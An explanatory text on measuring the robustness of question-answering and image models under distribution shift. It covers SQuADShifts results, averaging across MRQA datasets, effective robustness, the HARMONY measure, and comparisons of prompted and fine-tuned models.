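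A probit scale allows for this by stretching both ends of the range. It converts a percentage score to the point on a standard bell curve with that percentage of the area to its left, so 50 becomes 0, 84 becomes about 1 and 97.7 becomes about 2. On this scale, BiDAF and BERT-Large drop by almost the same amount on Amazon, BiDAF by 0.59 (from 0.75 to 0.16) and BERT-Large by 0.58 (from 1.45 to 0.87). People drop by only 0.24.

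On the probit scale, the straight line also fits better for Reddit and Amazon, where it accounts for 94% of the variation, but not for the *Times* (96%). All the slopes on that scale are below 1. Better models did better on the new text, but there is little sign that they were more robust than expected from their SQuAD scores. Later researchers call performance above such a line effective robustness. People score far above the line on all three sets, so the models' drops cannot be due entirely to ambiguous or unanswerable questions.

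### Explanations that failed

The new sets might contain more of the question types that models already answer poorly. To test this, Miller and colleagues measured each model's score on each type of SQuAD question, then calculated what it would score if only the mix of types changed. Suppose a model scored 75 when the answer was a place and 100 when it was a noun phrase. If SQuAD contained half of each, the model would average 87.5. On a new set with 70% places and 30% noun phrases, it should score 82.5.

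The mix of answer types varies. The *Times* set has more people's names, for instance, and the Amazon set has more adjective phrases. But these differences predict a loss of only 2 to 3 points on Reddit, where models lost 14.0 points. Differences in grammar between the question and the sentence containing the answer predict a loss of 1.9 points.

The researchers also classified 192 questions from each set by the reasoning they require. Questions that need outside knowledge to connect their wording to the passage made up 8.3% of the SQuAD sample, 20.3% of the Reddit sample and 18.8% of the Amazon sample. Despite these differences, the calculation based on the reasoning categories predicted almost no drop. Questions that require combining several sentences were equally common in the *Times* and Amazon samples, at 16.7%, although models' performance dropped far more on Amazon.

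Differences in the number of words or sentences per passage did not explain the drops either, and neither did faulty questions. After the researchers removed malformed questions and wrong answers from part of the Amazon set, the models' average score changed by less than 0.1 points.

The calculations assume that a question of a given type is as hard on a product review as on a Wikipedia article, so they test only whether the mix of question types has changed. The reasoning calculation is also imprecise, because 8.3% of 192 is only 16 questions. Still, their failure to explain the drop suggests that models do worse on Reddit and Amazon even on the same types of question. The study did not measure the effect of informal writing, but it is an obvious possible cause, since Wikipedia and the *Times* publish edited prose and most Reddit users and Amazon reviewers have no editor.

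### Does training on more datasets help?

Miller and colleagues also tested the five systems from the MRQA shared task that were public and would run. These had trained on five datasets besides SQuAD. Apple's system, Delphi, scored 88.0 on Reddit and 87.7 on Amazon, higher than any model from the SQuAD leaderboard and well above the line. It still trailed people by more than four points on each.

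Not all of Delphi's lead comes from the extra datasets. Delphi is built on XLNet, and it beats XLNet-123, which has almost the same SQuAD score, by only 3.1 points on Reddit and 2.0 on Amazon. Its developers also trained it to abstain on segments without an answer, which may account for some of that difference.

The other systems gained less. Lee and colleagues' model, which was trained to hide which dataset a question came from, scored 88.6 on SQuAD, 76.8 on Reddit and 76.0 on Amazon. MMIPN, a leaderboard model, scored 88.9 on SQuAD, 76.6 on Reddit and 75.0 on Amazon. Training on several sources evidently does not ensure robustness to a new one, and the study could not explain why it seemed to help Delphi more than the others.

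### Unfamiliar text compared with misleading sentences

The researchers also ran most of the same leaderboard models on Jia and Liang's AddSent and AddOneSent tests. Models that did better on SQuAD again tended to do better, but the scores were much more scattered. A straight line accounted for 73% of the variation on AddSent and 79% on AddOneSent. Using the probit scale raised the AddSent figure to 82%, still well below the figures for the new text sources.

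Two models with similar SQuAD scores show how the tests can give conflicting results. One is Reinforced Mnemonic Reader, a successor to the network that did best on AddSent in 2017. The other is a version of BiDAF with an added attention layer and ELMo's pretrained word representations.

| Model | SQuAD | AddSent | Reddit | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforced Mnemonic Reader | 86.7 | 58.5 | 70.1 | 66.6 |
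| BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo | 85.9 | 44.3 | 72.6 | 69.2 |

Reinforced Mnemonic Reader is 14.2 points ahead on passages with added misleading sentences, but behind on both informal sources. Resistance to misleading sentences is therefore a poor predictor of how well a model handles unfamiliar writing, at least among models with similar SQuAD scores.

### What the design leaves out

Miller and colleagues held the procedure constant, so they could attribute the drops to the source of the text much more confidently than a comparison of existing datasets allows. But the text also influences which questions people write. A worker reading a review of a frying pan will ask different things from one reading an encyclopedia article, so the drops combine the effects of harder passages and different questions.

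*Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025) keeps each question the same and changes only the passage. It replaces SQuAD passages with other versions from Wikipedia's editing history, so the changes were made by real editors. However, these edits change the text much less than a move from Wikipedia to Reddit does.

The SQuADShifts questions also keep SQuAD's format, so the people who wrote them could see the passage, and every question has an answer in it. By contrast, a shopper who wants to know whether a pan is safe in the oven asks before reading the reviews, may use different words from the reviewers, and may not find an answer there. Repeating SQuAD's procedure probably also reproduced some of the original question writers' habits, so shortcuts that depend on those habits may still work on the new sets.

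Researchers have since used SQuADShifts to study how to predict a model's performance on new text that has no reference answers. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) fine-tuned many copies of two small language models, GPT-2 Medium and OPT-125M, on SQuAD. The method measures, without reference answers, how closely pairs of copies agree on SQuAD and on the new text. It then fits a line to these agreement scores on the probit scale. If this line matches the one for F1, the method can convert each copy's SQuAD score into a prediction for the new text.

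The predictions were off by an average of 6.3% on Amazon and 3.5% on Reddit when each copy started with a different random final layer. When the copies differed only in the order of their training examples, the errors rose to 10.3% and 9.6%, because the copies shared too many mistakes on the new text and so agreed too often. The method also depends on a linear relation between ordinary and out-of-distribution scores. According to the paper, this relation breaks down on SearchQA, where the kind of question changes along with the text.

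## Why combine many test sets, and how is the score computed?

Reinforced Mnemonic Reader beats a BiDAF model with ELMo on passages with misleading sentences, but loses to it on Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. With a dozen or more tests, such results become hard to weigh against one another, so researchers often combine them into one number. The most common is the macro-average, the mean of a model's scores on several datasets:

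M = (1/D) × Σ s

Here D is the number of datasets, and Σ s adds up the model's scores on them. Every dataset counts equally, whatever its size.

Equal weighting makes a large difference when dataset sizes vary. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) averages F1 over 15 datasets other than SQuAD. The largest, SearchQA, has 16,980 questions and the smallest, RACE, has 674. Pooling all the questions would give SearchQA 18% of the weight and RACE less than 1%. The macro-average gives each dataset 6.7%, so one RACE question counts as much as 25 SearchQA questions. Equal weights stop one very large dataset from dominating the result, though neither weighting reflects how often people ask each kind of question.

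### What averaging is supposed to achieve

One reason to average scores is that each dataset has quirks, which matter less when they affect only one score among many. In the MRQA shared task, D-Net beat Delphi by 6.0 F1 points on ComplexWebQuestions, far more than on any other dataset. Testing on that dataset alone would have greatly overstated D-Net's lead, which averages 1.7 points over all 12 datasets and 1.3 without ComplexWebQuestions.

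This argument assumes that the quirks are unrelated. Suppose that a model's score on each of 12 datasets differs from its true ability by about 6 points, with some scores too high and others too low at random. The error in the mean will typically be about 6/√12, or 1.7 points. But if all 12 datasets reward the same shortcut and every score is 6 points too high, the mean will also be 6 points too high.

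A second argument is that developers can easily tune a system to one familiar test, but less easily to a dozen, especially if some are secret. The MRQA results allow a rough check for such tuning because six of the 12 test datasets were hidden. Fisch and colleagues report that D-Net led the BERT-Large baseline by 11.5 points on the six datasets with development data and by 10.0 on the hidden six. Heavy tuning to the familiar datasets would have produced a larger difference than 1.5 points, which is well within the normal variation between datasets. However, a hidden dataset protects against tuning only until its identity is published, so developers of later systems could look at all 12.

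Averaging over a fixed collection of datasets also makes papers comparable. Awadalla and colleagues complain that new methods often go untested on comparable robustness datasets, or on any at all, which makes it hard to tell whether the field is progressing. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, where they surveyed 16 papers on uncertainty probes, small classifiers that use a language model's internal activity to predict whether its answer is right. Thirteen of the papers tested their probes out of distribution, and no two of them used the same combination of datasets.

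Their own experiments show that the choice can change which method scores higher. They tested probes on questions with short answers, using a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When both methods were trained on a mixture of other datasets, one called HUQ-SATMD scored 0.59 and a simpler one, SAPLMA, scored 0.46. When both were trained on just one other question-answering dataset, HUQ-SATMD scored −0.14 and SAPLMA scored 0.26.

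A shared collection solves this problem only if everyone uses the same version of each dataset and scores it the same way. For example, scores on MRQA's reduced version of DROP are not comparable with scores on the original. Even comparable results are misleading if the datasets are unsuitable.

### Estimating performance on a new dataset

The most ambitious argument for averaging is that the average predicts how a model will do on untested data. If the datasets resemble a random sample of the uses people might have for a reading-comprehension model, the model's mean score on them estimates its average performance across all those uses.

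On this view, the unit of sampling is the dataset rather than the question. The 12 MRQA test sets contain about 15,000 questions, but the sample size for predicting performance on a new source is 12. More questions about children's stories and biology textbooks would make the scores on those datasets more precise without showing how a model does on legal contracts.

D-Net's gain over the BERT-Large baseline can serve as an example. These are the gains in F1, calculated from the scores that Fisch and colleagues published:

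| Dataset | Gain | Dataset | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | 8.7 | BioProcess | 12.0 |
| DROP | 18.0 | ComplexWebQuestions | 9.2 |
| DuoRC | 11.5 | MCTest | 8.6 |
| RACE | 12.1 | QAMR | 8.7 |
| RelationExtraction | 4.3 | QAST | 8.0 |
| TextbookQA | 14.4 | TREC | 13.2 |

The mean gain is 10.7 points, and the standard deviation, which measures how much the gains vary, is 3.6. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of datasets gives the standard error of the mean, 3.6/√12, or 1.0. If the 12 datasets were a random sample, the average gain over all possible datasets would probably lie between 8.5 and 13.0 points (a 95% confidence interval).

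The gain on any single new dataset is much less certain, because it will differ from the average gain about as much as the gains on these 12 do. If the gains follow a bell curve, the corresponding range is about 2.5 to 19 points. So someone with a new source of text could be fairly confident that D-Net would beat the baseline, but not about the size of the gain.

D-Net's lead over Delphi averages 1.7 points, with a standard error of 0.5, which suggests that D-Net is better on average. But the range for its lead on a single new dataset is about −2.6 to 6.1 points, so Delphi might well do better on the dataset a particular user cares about.

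These calculations depend on random sampling, but the MRQA organisers chose from existing English datasets that could be converted to the extractive format. They also report that D-Net gained about 12 points on datasets whose questions were written about the passage, and about 9 on those whose questions were written independently of it. With so few datasets, that difference could be due to chance. If it is real, the overall mean overstates the gain for users who ask questions before seeing the text, as people using a search engine do.

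The standard error also assumes that each dataset supplies independent evidence, so it will be too small if several datasets share a source or a shortcut.

### The mean, the worst dataset and the average rank

A good mean score can hide a very poor result on one dataset, so someone who needs a system to work acceptably everywhere might prefer to compare each system's lowest score. One could also rank the systems on each dataset and average the ranks, so that a dataset with unusually large differences between systems doesn't dominate the result.

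The table compares these methods on the six MRQA datasets with development data. Besides D-Net and Delphi, it includes Fuji Xerox's CLER and a BERT system from the Allen Institute for AI. The ranks cover only these four systems, and tied systems share a rank.

| F1 | D-Net | Delphi | CLER | Allen Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | 75.3 | 72.0 | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| DROP | 61.5 | 58.9 | 47.5 | 53.2 |
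| DuoRC | 66.6 | 63.4 | 62.9 | 53.5 |
| RACE | 53.5 | 53.9 | 45.0 | 48.7 |
| RelationExtraction | 89.0 | 87.9 | 87.7 | 87.9 |
| TextbookQA | 67.6 | 65.5 | 62.9 | 51.9 |
| **Mean** | 68.9 | 66.9 | 62.5 | 61.4 |
| **Worst dataset** | 53.5 | 53.9 | 45.0 | 48.7 |
| **Mean rank** | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 3.1 |

D-Net has the better mean score and mean rank, but Delphi's lowest score is higher, at 53.9 against D-Net's 53.5. That 0.4-point lead could easily be chance, because a score from RACE's 1,502 test questions has a margin of error of roughly two points either way.

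CLER has a higher mean than the Allen Institute's system because it leads by 9.4 points on DuoRC and 11.0 on TextbookQA. The Allen Institute's system leads on the other four datasets, so it has the better mean rank, and its worst score is 3.7 points higher than CLER's. Which system is better depends on whether one cares more about large differences on a few datasets or small differences on many. Adding the hidden datasets also reverses the order of the means. Over all 12 test datasets, the Allen Institute's system averages 66.3 and CLER 66.1.

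Ranks don't show how far apart scores are. On RelationExtraction, the Allen Institute's 0.2-point lead over CLER puts it more than one place ahead, while CLER's 11.0-point lead on TextbookQA puts it only one place ahead. A system's mean rank can also change when another team enters or withdraws, even though its own answers stay the same.

The worst score has the opposite problem of relying on very little data. Nine of the 11 systems whose scores Fisch and colleagues list, including the two baselines, scored lowest on RACE, and the other two scored lowest on DROP. Comparing worst scores therefore mostly means comparing scores on RACE. A low score on RACE does not necessarily show a lack of robustness, because RACE is a hard exam and its conversion from multiple choice may have left some questions ambiguous. A dataset with many faulty questions could decide the comparison because every system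 does badly on it.

For most purposes, the mean is a better summary than the worst score, as long as the individual scores appear beside it. The worst score is more useful when the datasets represent specific uses and a failure in any of them would be serious.

### Effective robustness

All three methods reward a system for being good at reading comprehension in general as well as for coping with unfamiliar data.

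*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way to separate the two. In its example, one model's accuracy falls from 80% on the ordinary test to 75% on a shifted one, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is slightly more accurate on the shifted test, but Taori and colleagues would call the first more robust because it loses only 5 points, while the second loses 14.

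Their measure, effective robustness, compares a model's out-of-distribution score with the score that its in-distribution performance predicts:

ρ = s_OOD − β(s_ID)

Here s_OOD and s_ID are the model's out-of-distribution and in-distribution scores, and β is the out-of-distribution score predicted from s_ID. Researchers find β by fitting a line to a plot of comparison models' out-of-distribution scores against their in-distribution scores. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero.

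The line usually fits better after the scores are converted to a logit scale. The logit of a score p, written as a fraction, is ln(p / (1 − p)). Much like the probit scale, it stretches the top and bottom of the range. A score of 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 1.4, 90% becomes 2.2 and 99% becomes 4.6.

The SQuAD and Amazon scores that Miller and colleagues published can illustrate the calculation. BiDAF scored 77.2 F1 on SQuAD and 56.2 on Amazon, and BERT-Large scored 92.7 and 80.8. The line through these two models on the logit scale is

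logit(predicted Amazon score) = 0.90 × logit(SQuAD score) − 0.85

XLNet-123 scored 94.9 on SQuAD, and the logit of 0.949 is 2.92. The formula gives 1.78, which converts back to an F1 of 85.6.

| | SQuAD | Amazon | Predicted Amazon | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 85.7 | 85.6 | +0.1 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 81.7 | 86.0 | −4.3 |
| People | 95.1 | 92.1 | 86.0 | +6.1 |

XLNet-123 scores almost exactly as predicted. XLNet scores well below its prediction, perhaps because of its apparent technical fault, and people again score far above theirs.

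The choice of scale affects the result. A straight line through the unconverted scores predicts 84.3 for XLNet-123 and 84.6 for XLNet, so their effective robustness is +1.4 and −2.9, respectively. Most of XLNet-123's apparent advantage on that scale comes from fitting a straight line to a curved trend.

A line through two models is only an illustration. It passes exactly through both, so it always gives them an effective robustness of zero, and it can't show how much models normally scatter. A real fit uses all the comparison models. Taori and colleagues used 78 standard image models, and Miller and colleagues used more than 100 reading-comprehension models. On the unconverted scale, the slope through all of Miller and colleagues' models is 1.36, compared with 1.59 for the line through these two models.

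Awadalla and colleagues plotted each model's mean F1 on their 15 outside datasets against its F1 on SQuAD, then measured how far the model was above the trend for fully fine-tuned models. This measure keeps the advantages of averaging and corrects for performance on SQuAD. It does not show whether a model is slightly above the trend on all 15 datasets or far above it on only two.

### Becoming more robust by getting worse

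The main objection to effective robustness is that a model can gain it by doing worse on the ordinary test. Suppose a change in training lowers BERT-Large's SQuAD score from 92.7 to 88.0 and its Amazon score from 80.8 to 78.0. For a SQuAD score of 88.0, the line predicts only 72.0 on Amazon, so the model's effective robustness rises from 0 to +6.0 even though it does worse on both datasets.

Taori and colleagues raised this objection themselves and found a case of it in image models trained to resist tiny adversarial changes to pixels. They tested the models on sets of nearly identical video frames, counting the worst result in each set. On one such test, the models' effective robustness averaged 6.7 percentage points, but those built on a standard network called ResNet-50 were on average 8.5 points less accurate than without the special training.

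They therefore added a second measure, relative robustness, which is the out-of-distribution score after a change in training minus the score before it. For the imaginary BERT-Large, it is 78.0 − 80.8, or −2.8. They consider a change useful only if both measures are positive. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) similarly describes an ideal model as having both high effective robustness and high out-of-distribution accuracy.

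Effective robustness is still useful for understanding models, because it can reveal a training method that breaks the usual link between ordinary and out-of-distribution scores. A later method might keep that benefit without the loss in ordinary performance. But the out-of-distribution score matters more when choosing a model for unfamiliar text.

The prediction can also be wrong, especially for models unlike those used to fit the line. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) compared some much weaker image classifiers with a line fitted to standard neural networks. Their scores were close to the line on four of seven shifted test sets and farther from it on the other three.

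One of those three, ImageNet-A, consists of images that a ResNet-50 model had misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than ResNet-50 scored near chance on it, while accuracy rose steeply for stronger models, so they had to fit two lines that meet at ResNet-50. Reading-comprehension questions selected because a particular model got them wrong might produce a similar bend, and a single line would then be inaccurate for models on either side of the bend.

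The measure also requires a clear in-distribution test. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) points out that the original version uses only one such test, and the paper fits separate lines for image models trained on two different datasets. A model's effective robustness therefore depends partly on which other models it is compared with.

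### How well does an average represent its parts?

Stacey and colleagues averaged their results over several datasets so that no single dataset's quirks would dominate, but they kept short and long answers separate. SAPLMA's results with the language model Llama-3.1-8B show why. After training on a mixture of other datasets, SAPLMA scored 0.46 on questions with short answers and 0.03, close to chance, on tasks with long ones. A single average would be about 0.25, far from both scores.

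The same thing can happen inside a single dataset. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, give the example of a biology test made up mostly of questions on one branch of the subject. A model that is good only at that branch would appear to be good at biology. They propose a measure called HARMONY to detect such cases. It starts by dividing a dataset into groups of questions, or subdomains, to which a model responds in similar ways. Each subdomain then gets a weight:

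p_i ∝ w_i × exp(−((a_i − μ) / b)²)

Here w_i is the subdomain's share of the questions, a_i is the model's accuracy on it, μ is the model's overall accuracy, and b sets how quickly the weight falls as a_i moves away from μ. A subdomain gets a large weight if it contains many questions and the model's accuracy on it is close to the overall figure. The weights are scaled to add up to 1, and HARMONY measures how evenly they are spread over the k subdomains:

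H = −(1 / ln k) × Σ p_i × ln p_i

H is 1 when all the weights are equal and near 0 when one subdomain has almost all of the weight.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues calculated HARMONY for 36 language models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. They then removed questions that were too similar to others, to reduce the influence of overrepresented subdomains. Accuracy stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but often changed significantly on PubMedQA, which covers biomedical research. In general, accuracy changed more on benchmarks with low HARMONY. But the researchers also removed a larger share of questions from those benchmarks, which may explain some of the difference.

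HARMONY is easy to misread because it can be low even when a model is equally accurate in every subdomain. Suppose a benchmark has three subdomains with 80%, 10% and 10% of the questions, and a model gets 70% right in each. The average matches the model's accuracy in every subdomain, but HARMONY is only 0.58 because the subdomains are unequal in size.

A high value can also occur when the scores are far apart, because b normally grows with the spread of the scores. Applied to D-Net's results, with the 12 MRQA test sets as equal subdomains, the formula gives about 0.85, although D-Net's scores range from 53.5 on RACE to 89.0 on RelationExtraction. Uzunoğlu and colleagues recommend using HARMONY alongside the results for each subdomain.

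## Does any method do better elsewhere than its ordinary score predicts?

A model that scores higher than its predecessors on SQuAD usually scores higher on unfamiliar datasets too. To test whether a method improves on this pattern, researchers measure effective robustness, the amount by which a model's out-of-distribution score exceeds the score predicted by the trend across comparison models. In 2022, Awadalla and colleagues made the largest such comparison in question answering, with more than 350 models. Almost all the fine-tuned models followed one trend. The main exceptions had been trained on few or none of SQuAD's training questions, so it is hard to tell whether they were better on unfamiliar data or just worse on SQuAD.

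### More than 350 models on one plot

The results describe language models that predate ChatGPT and had between 11 million and 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. SQuAD's development set was the in-distribution test, and the 15 outside datasets were the four SQuADShifts sets and 11 from the MRQA shared task. All 15 are natural distribution shifts, so the study does not measure how well models handle misleading sentences or adversarially written questions.

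The researchers plotted outside scores against SQuAD scores and drew the comparison trend through models they had fine-tuned in the usual way. For each of these models, they added a new output layer that predicts where the answer starts and ends, then trained the whole network on SQuAD.

Architecture made no visible difference to effective robustness. BERT processes a whole text at once, GPT-2 works from left to right, and T5 combines the two designs, yet all three types followed the same trend when they had the same kind of output layer. The models were pretrained on different text, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled. Among BERT and GPT-2 models, the number of parameters was not strongly correlated with effective robustness either.

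Awadalla and colleagues found no noticeable gain or loss in robustness from four fine-tuning methods, including LoRA, that change only a small part of the network and so might be expected to preserve more of what it learned in pretraining. They also tested RXF and FreeLB, two training methods designed to make models more robust. Models trained with either one did about as well elsewhere as their ordinary scores predicted. Earlier evaluations of such methods had compared only a few models and not tested question answering extensively.

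Chance differences between training runs probably did not hide a real effect. When the researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large six times, varying the order of the data and the initial weights of the output layer, its effective robustness hardly changed.

### Models that answer from a prompt

Zero-shot models and models using in-context learning were well above the trend. A zero-shot model receives only the passage and the question. With in-context learning, the prompt also contains solved examples (one or four from SQuAD in this study), but the model's parameters stay the same.

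Few-shot fine-tuning, which does change the parameters, used between 16 and 1,024 SQuAD questions. Models given a new layer to predict the answer span stayed near the ordinary trend, while models that kept their original output layer and learned to write the answer after a prompt were above it.

| How the model learned the task | SQuAD questions used | Position on the plot |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, new output layer | All training questions | Defines the trend |
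| Few-shot fine-tuning, new output layer | 16 to 1,024 | Near the trend |
| Few-shot fine-tuning with a prompt | 16 to 1,024 | Above the trend |
| In-context learning | 1 or 4 | Well above the trend |
| Zero-shot use | None | Well above the trend |

GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo were the most robust of the few-shot models that used a prompt. As the number of training questions rose from 16 to 1,024, their SQuAD scores improved but their effective robustness fell. They were also the largest of all the few-shot models, with more than a billion parameters each, so it is unclear from this study how much of their robustness came from their size and how much from their design.

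A model can be above the trend without scoring higher on unfamiliar data. The model with the best SQuAD score was fully fine-tuned. It scored more than 10 points higher on SQuAD than the best in-context model, but the two did about equally well on the outside datasets.

To fit everything into the in-context models' prompts, Awadalla and colleagues cut each test passage to 200 tokens. This must have removed some of the answers, and it may have lowered those models' scores. SQuAD's passages are fairly short, so the scores probably fell more on datasets with long passages. With full passages, the best in-context model might have overtaken the best fine-tuned one outside SQuAD.

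### Datasets that depart from the average

Most of the 15 datasets showed much the same pattern as the average, but three did not. On the new Wikipedia set from SQuADShifts, all the models scored nearly as well as on SQuAD, which left little room for any method to look more robust.

A gain on SQuAD brought a smaller gain on SearchQA than on the other datasets. Most zero-shot and in-context models also lost their advantage on SearchQA, and only the larger ones, GPT-J and OPT-175B, kept it. The 200-token cut may explain part of this for the in-context models, because SearchQA's passages are many search-engine snippets joined together.

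Models improved slowly on DROP until they reached about 70 F1 on SQuAD, and rapidly after that. ImageNet-A showed a similar bend for image models. A straight line fitted mostly to models above 70 F1 on SQuAD will be too steep for weaker models and will predict DROP scores that are too low for them. Those models will then seem robust only because they are on the flat part of the curve.

### Is SQuAD a fair reference for a prompted model?

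A model fine-tuned on SQuAD has an advantage on that dataset because it has learned what kinds of questions the crowdworkers asked and how long their answers usually were. SQuAD is as unfamiliar as the outside datasets for a zero-shot model. Its lower SQuAD score may be enough to give it high effective robustness, even if it does no better than the fine-tuned model on the outside datasets.

*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* demonstrates the problem in image classifiers. It compares models trained on ImageNet, a standard labelled collection, with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photos, by testing both on ImageNet-V2. Given the same ImageNet-V2 scores, the YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the reference, while the ImageNet models generally looked more robust when the reference was a test set drawn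 from YFCC.

The paper's remedy is to predict the out-of-distribution score from two reference scores, one for each training source:

logit(predicted score) = w₁ × logit(s₁) + w₂ × logit(s₂) + b

Here s₁ and s₂ are the model's scores on the two reference tests, and w₁, w₂ and b come from fitting the formula to many models. Some of these models were trained on one source and others on a mixture of both. The table shows effective robustness in percentage points, averaged over four shifted test sets. LAION is another collection of captioned images, and OpenCLIP is a set of publicly available models that were not used in the fitting.

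| Models | ImageNet as the only reference | Two references |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on YFCC | +2.6 | +0.8 |
| Trained on LAION | +6.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenCLIP, trained on LAION | +22.6 | +1.3 |

Most of these models' apparent robustness therefore came from the choice of reference. But the correction may go too far. If training on LAION's images does help a model handle unfamiliar ones, its higher score on the LAION test will include that benefit, and the formula will count it as ordinary ability.

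The same correction would be difficult to apply to Awadalla and colleagues' results. It requires knowing each model's training data and having a test set that represents it. No question-answering dataset represents the mixture of text that a model like OPT-175B was trained on, and the paper leaves language models to future work. Without such a test set, the 2022 results show that prompted models perform more evenly across datasets, but not that they adapt better to unfamiliar ones.

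Limited exposure to SQuAD cannot fully explain why prompted models are more robust, however. The few-shot models with a new output layer had also seen as few as 16 SQuAD questions, yet they were no more robust than fully fine-tuned ones. This may be because a new layer has to learn what counts as an answer from SQuAD alone, while a prompted model can draw on abilities it gained in pretraining. That would fit Awadalla and colleagues' observation that models with better zero-shot ability seem to generalise better after few-shot fine-tuning.

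### Does needing fewer examples make a model more robust?

If a model picks up SQuAD's quirks by training on it, then a model that reaches a given score with fewer training questions should do better elsewhere. Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* They trained models on samples of different sizes, then compared the out-of-distribution scores of models with equal in-distribution scores. Their 14 datasets covered extractive question answering, natural language inference and sentiment analysis (judging whether a review is positive or negative).

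Larger BERT models needed fewer examples in all three tasks, as did RoBERTa models pretrained on more text, up to a billion tokens. In question answering, neither change affected average robustness, which agrees with what Awadalla and colleagues found about size. But the average again hid differences, since more pretraining did improve robustness on BioASQ, the biomedical dataset.

Liu, Kumar and colleagues could not test prompts on extractive question answering, because the BERT-style models they used are poorly suited to answering such questions from a prompt. In the other two tasks, fine-tuning with a prompt made models more robust on average when training examples were scarce, but the advantage had disappeared by about 1,000 examples for inference and 130 for sentiment. Zero-shot models, which had seen no examples, were no more robust than those fine-tuned with prompts and sometimes less,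 so keeping a model away from the reference dataset evidently does not guarantee robustness.

Later comparisons of fine-tuning and in-context learning are also mixed. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark of 20 datasets across five tasks, with larger distribution shifts than earlier studies had used. Given enough training data, small fine-tuned models did much better than large language models in distribution, but large models with in-context examples did better out of distribution. That is a stronger result for in-context learning than the tie in Awadalla and colleagues' study. But the models also differed in size, so the learning method alone may not explain the difference.

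Two controlled studies compare the methods more directly, although neither uses ordinary reading-comprehension datasets. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave models the same information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. Overall, the models applied it more flexibly when it was in the prompt, though fine-tuning also worked in some cases where earlier research had found it failed. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) taught models artificial languages defined by formal rules. Fine-tuning was better on the language the models had learned, but the two methods were almost equal on languages increasingly different from it. Awadalla and colleagues observed the same trade-off between SQuAD and the outside datasets.

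### When the trend breaks or reverses

Effective robustness is meaningful only if ordinary scores predict out-of-distribution scores. *Accuracy on the Line* tested this with more than 3,000 image models. On one remake of the CIFAR-10 image collection, a straight line on the probit scale accounted for 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 models. Training a model for longer or on more images from the same source moved it along the line but not off it.

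Other shifts were much less regular. In Camelyon17, models detect tumours in tissue images, and the out-of-distribution images come from a hospital that contributed no training images. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one, so a line fitted to these scores can't usefully predict a model's accuracy there.

Models with higher ordinary scores can even do worse elsewhere. If cows stand on grass and camels on sand in the training pictures, and a shifted test swaps the backgrounds, then the more a model relies on the background, the better it does on the ordinary test and the worse it does on the shifted one. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found inverse relationships in Camelyon17 and, to varying degrees, in four of five other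 datasets.

Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed these cases because of which models those studies plotted. When they followed individual Camelyon17 models through training, out-of-distribution accuracy often fell while ordinary accuracy rose. When they plotted only models trained for the same length of time and combined all the starting points, the pattern disappeared.

This criticism could apply to question answering too. For several fine-tuning methods, Awadalla and colleagues kept the version of each model with the best validation score. If the validation questions came from SQuAD, a version that did slightly worse on SQuAD and better elsewhere would not have appeared in the plot. However, when Teney and colleagues re-examined another team's published results, they found an inverse relationship in natural language inference but a positive one in question answering. They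 attribute the difference to milder shifts between the question-answering datasets.

Wrong labels in the training data can also reverse the trend. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 models to classify satellite images in which the region was a misleading cue. When many training labels were wrong and the models had memorised them all, models with higher ordinary accuracy tended to have lower out-of-distribution accuracy. The relationship was positive when the labels were correct, and weaker but still positive when the models had not memorised the wrong labels.

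A model cannot memorise a wrong label using the features that normally determine the answer, so it gives weight to irrelevant ones. These do little harm until a shift changes them. Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple classifier that adds up weighted features and answers "yes" if the total is positive. Under certain conditions, the probability that a shift turns a "yes" into a "no" is at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

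Γ = n × (τγ − C/n)² / (2σ²M²)

Here n is the number of irrelevant features the classifier uses, and τ and M are the smallest and largest weights it gives them. γ measures how strongly the average shift pushes against those weights, σ measures how much the shift varies, and C is the largest total that any example receives. If τ = M = σ = 1, γ = 0.5 and C = 2, the shift overturns at least 36% of the "yes" answers with 10 irrelevant features and more than 99% with 50. In the researchers' simulations with noisy labels, more training data raised ordinary accuracy but lowered out-of-distribution accuracy, because the classifier had more wrong labels to memorise.

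SQuAD's reference answers are somewhat noisy because crowdworkers often disagree about where an answer ends. But Awadalla and colleagues trained their standard models for only two passes through the data, which is probably too few to memorise every inconsistency. The positive trend among these models is therefore compatible with Sanyal and colleagues' results.

### Does the trend hold for newer language models?

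Fine-tuned language models tend to follow the same line relating ordinary scores to scores on shifted data, even when their pretraining text differs. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* found this for GPT, OPT and Llama models fine-tuned on SQuAD and tested on the SQuADShifts sets. Image models with different pretraining often follow different lines. The researchers suspect that the text collections used to pretrain language models are more alike.

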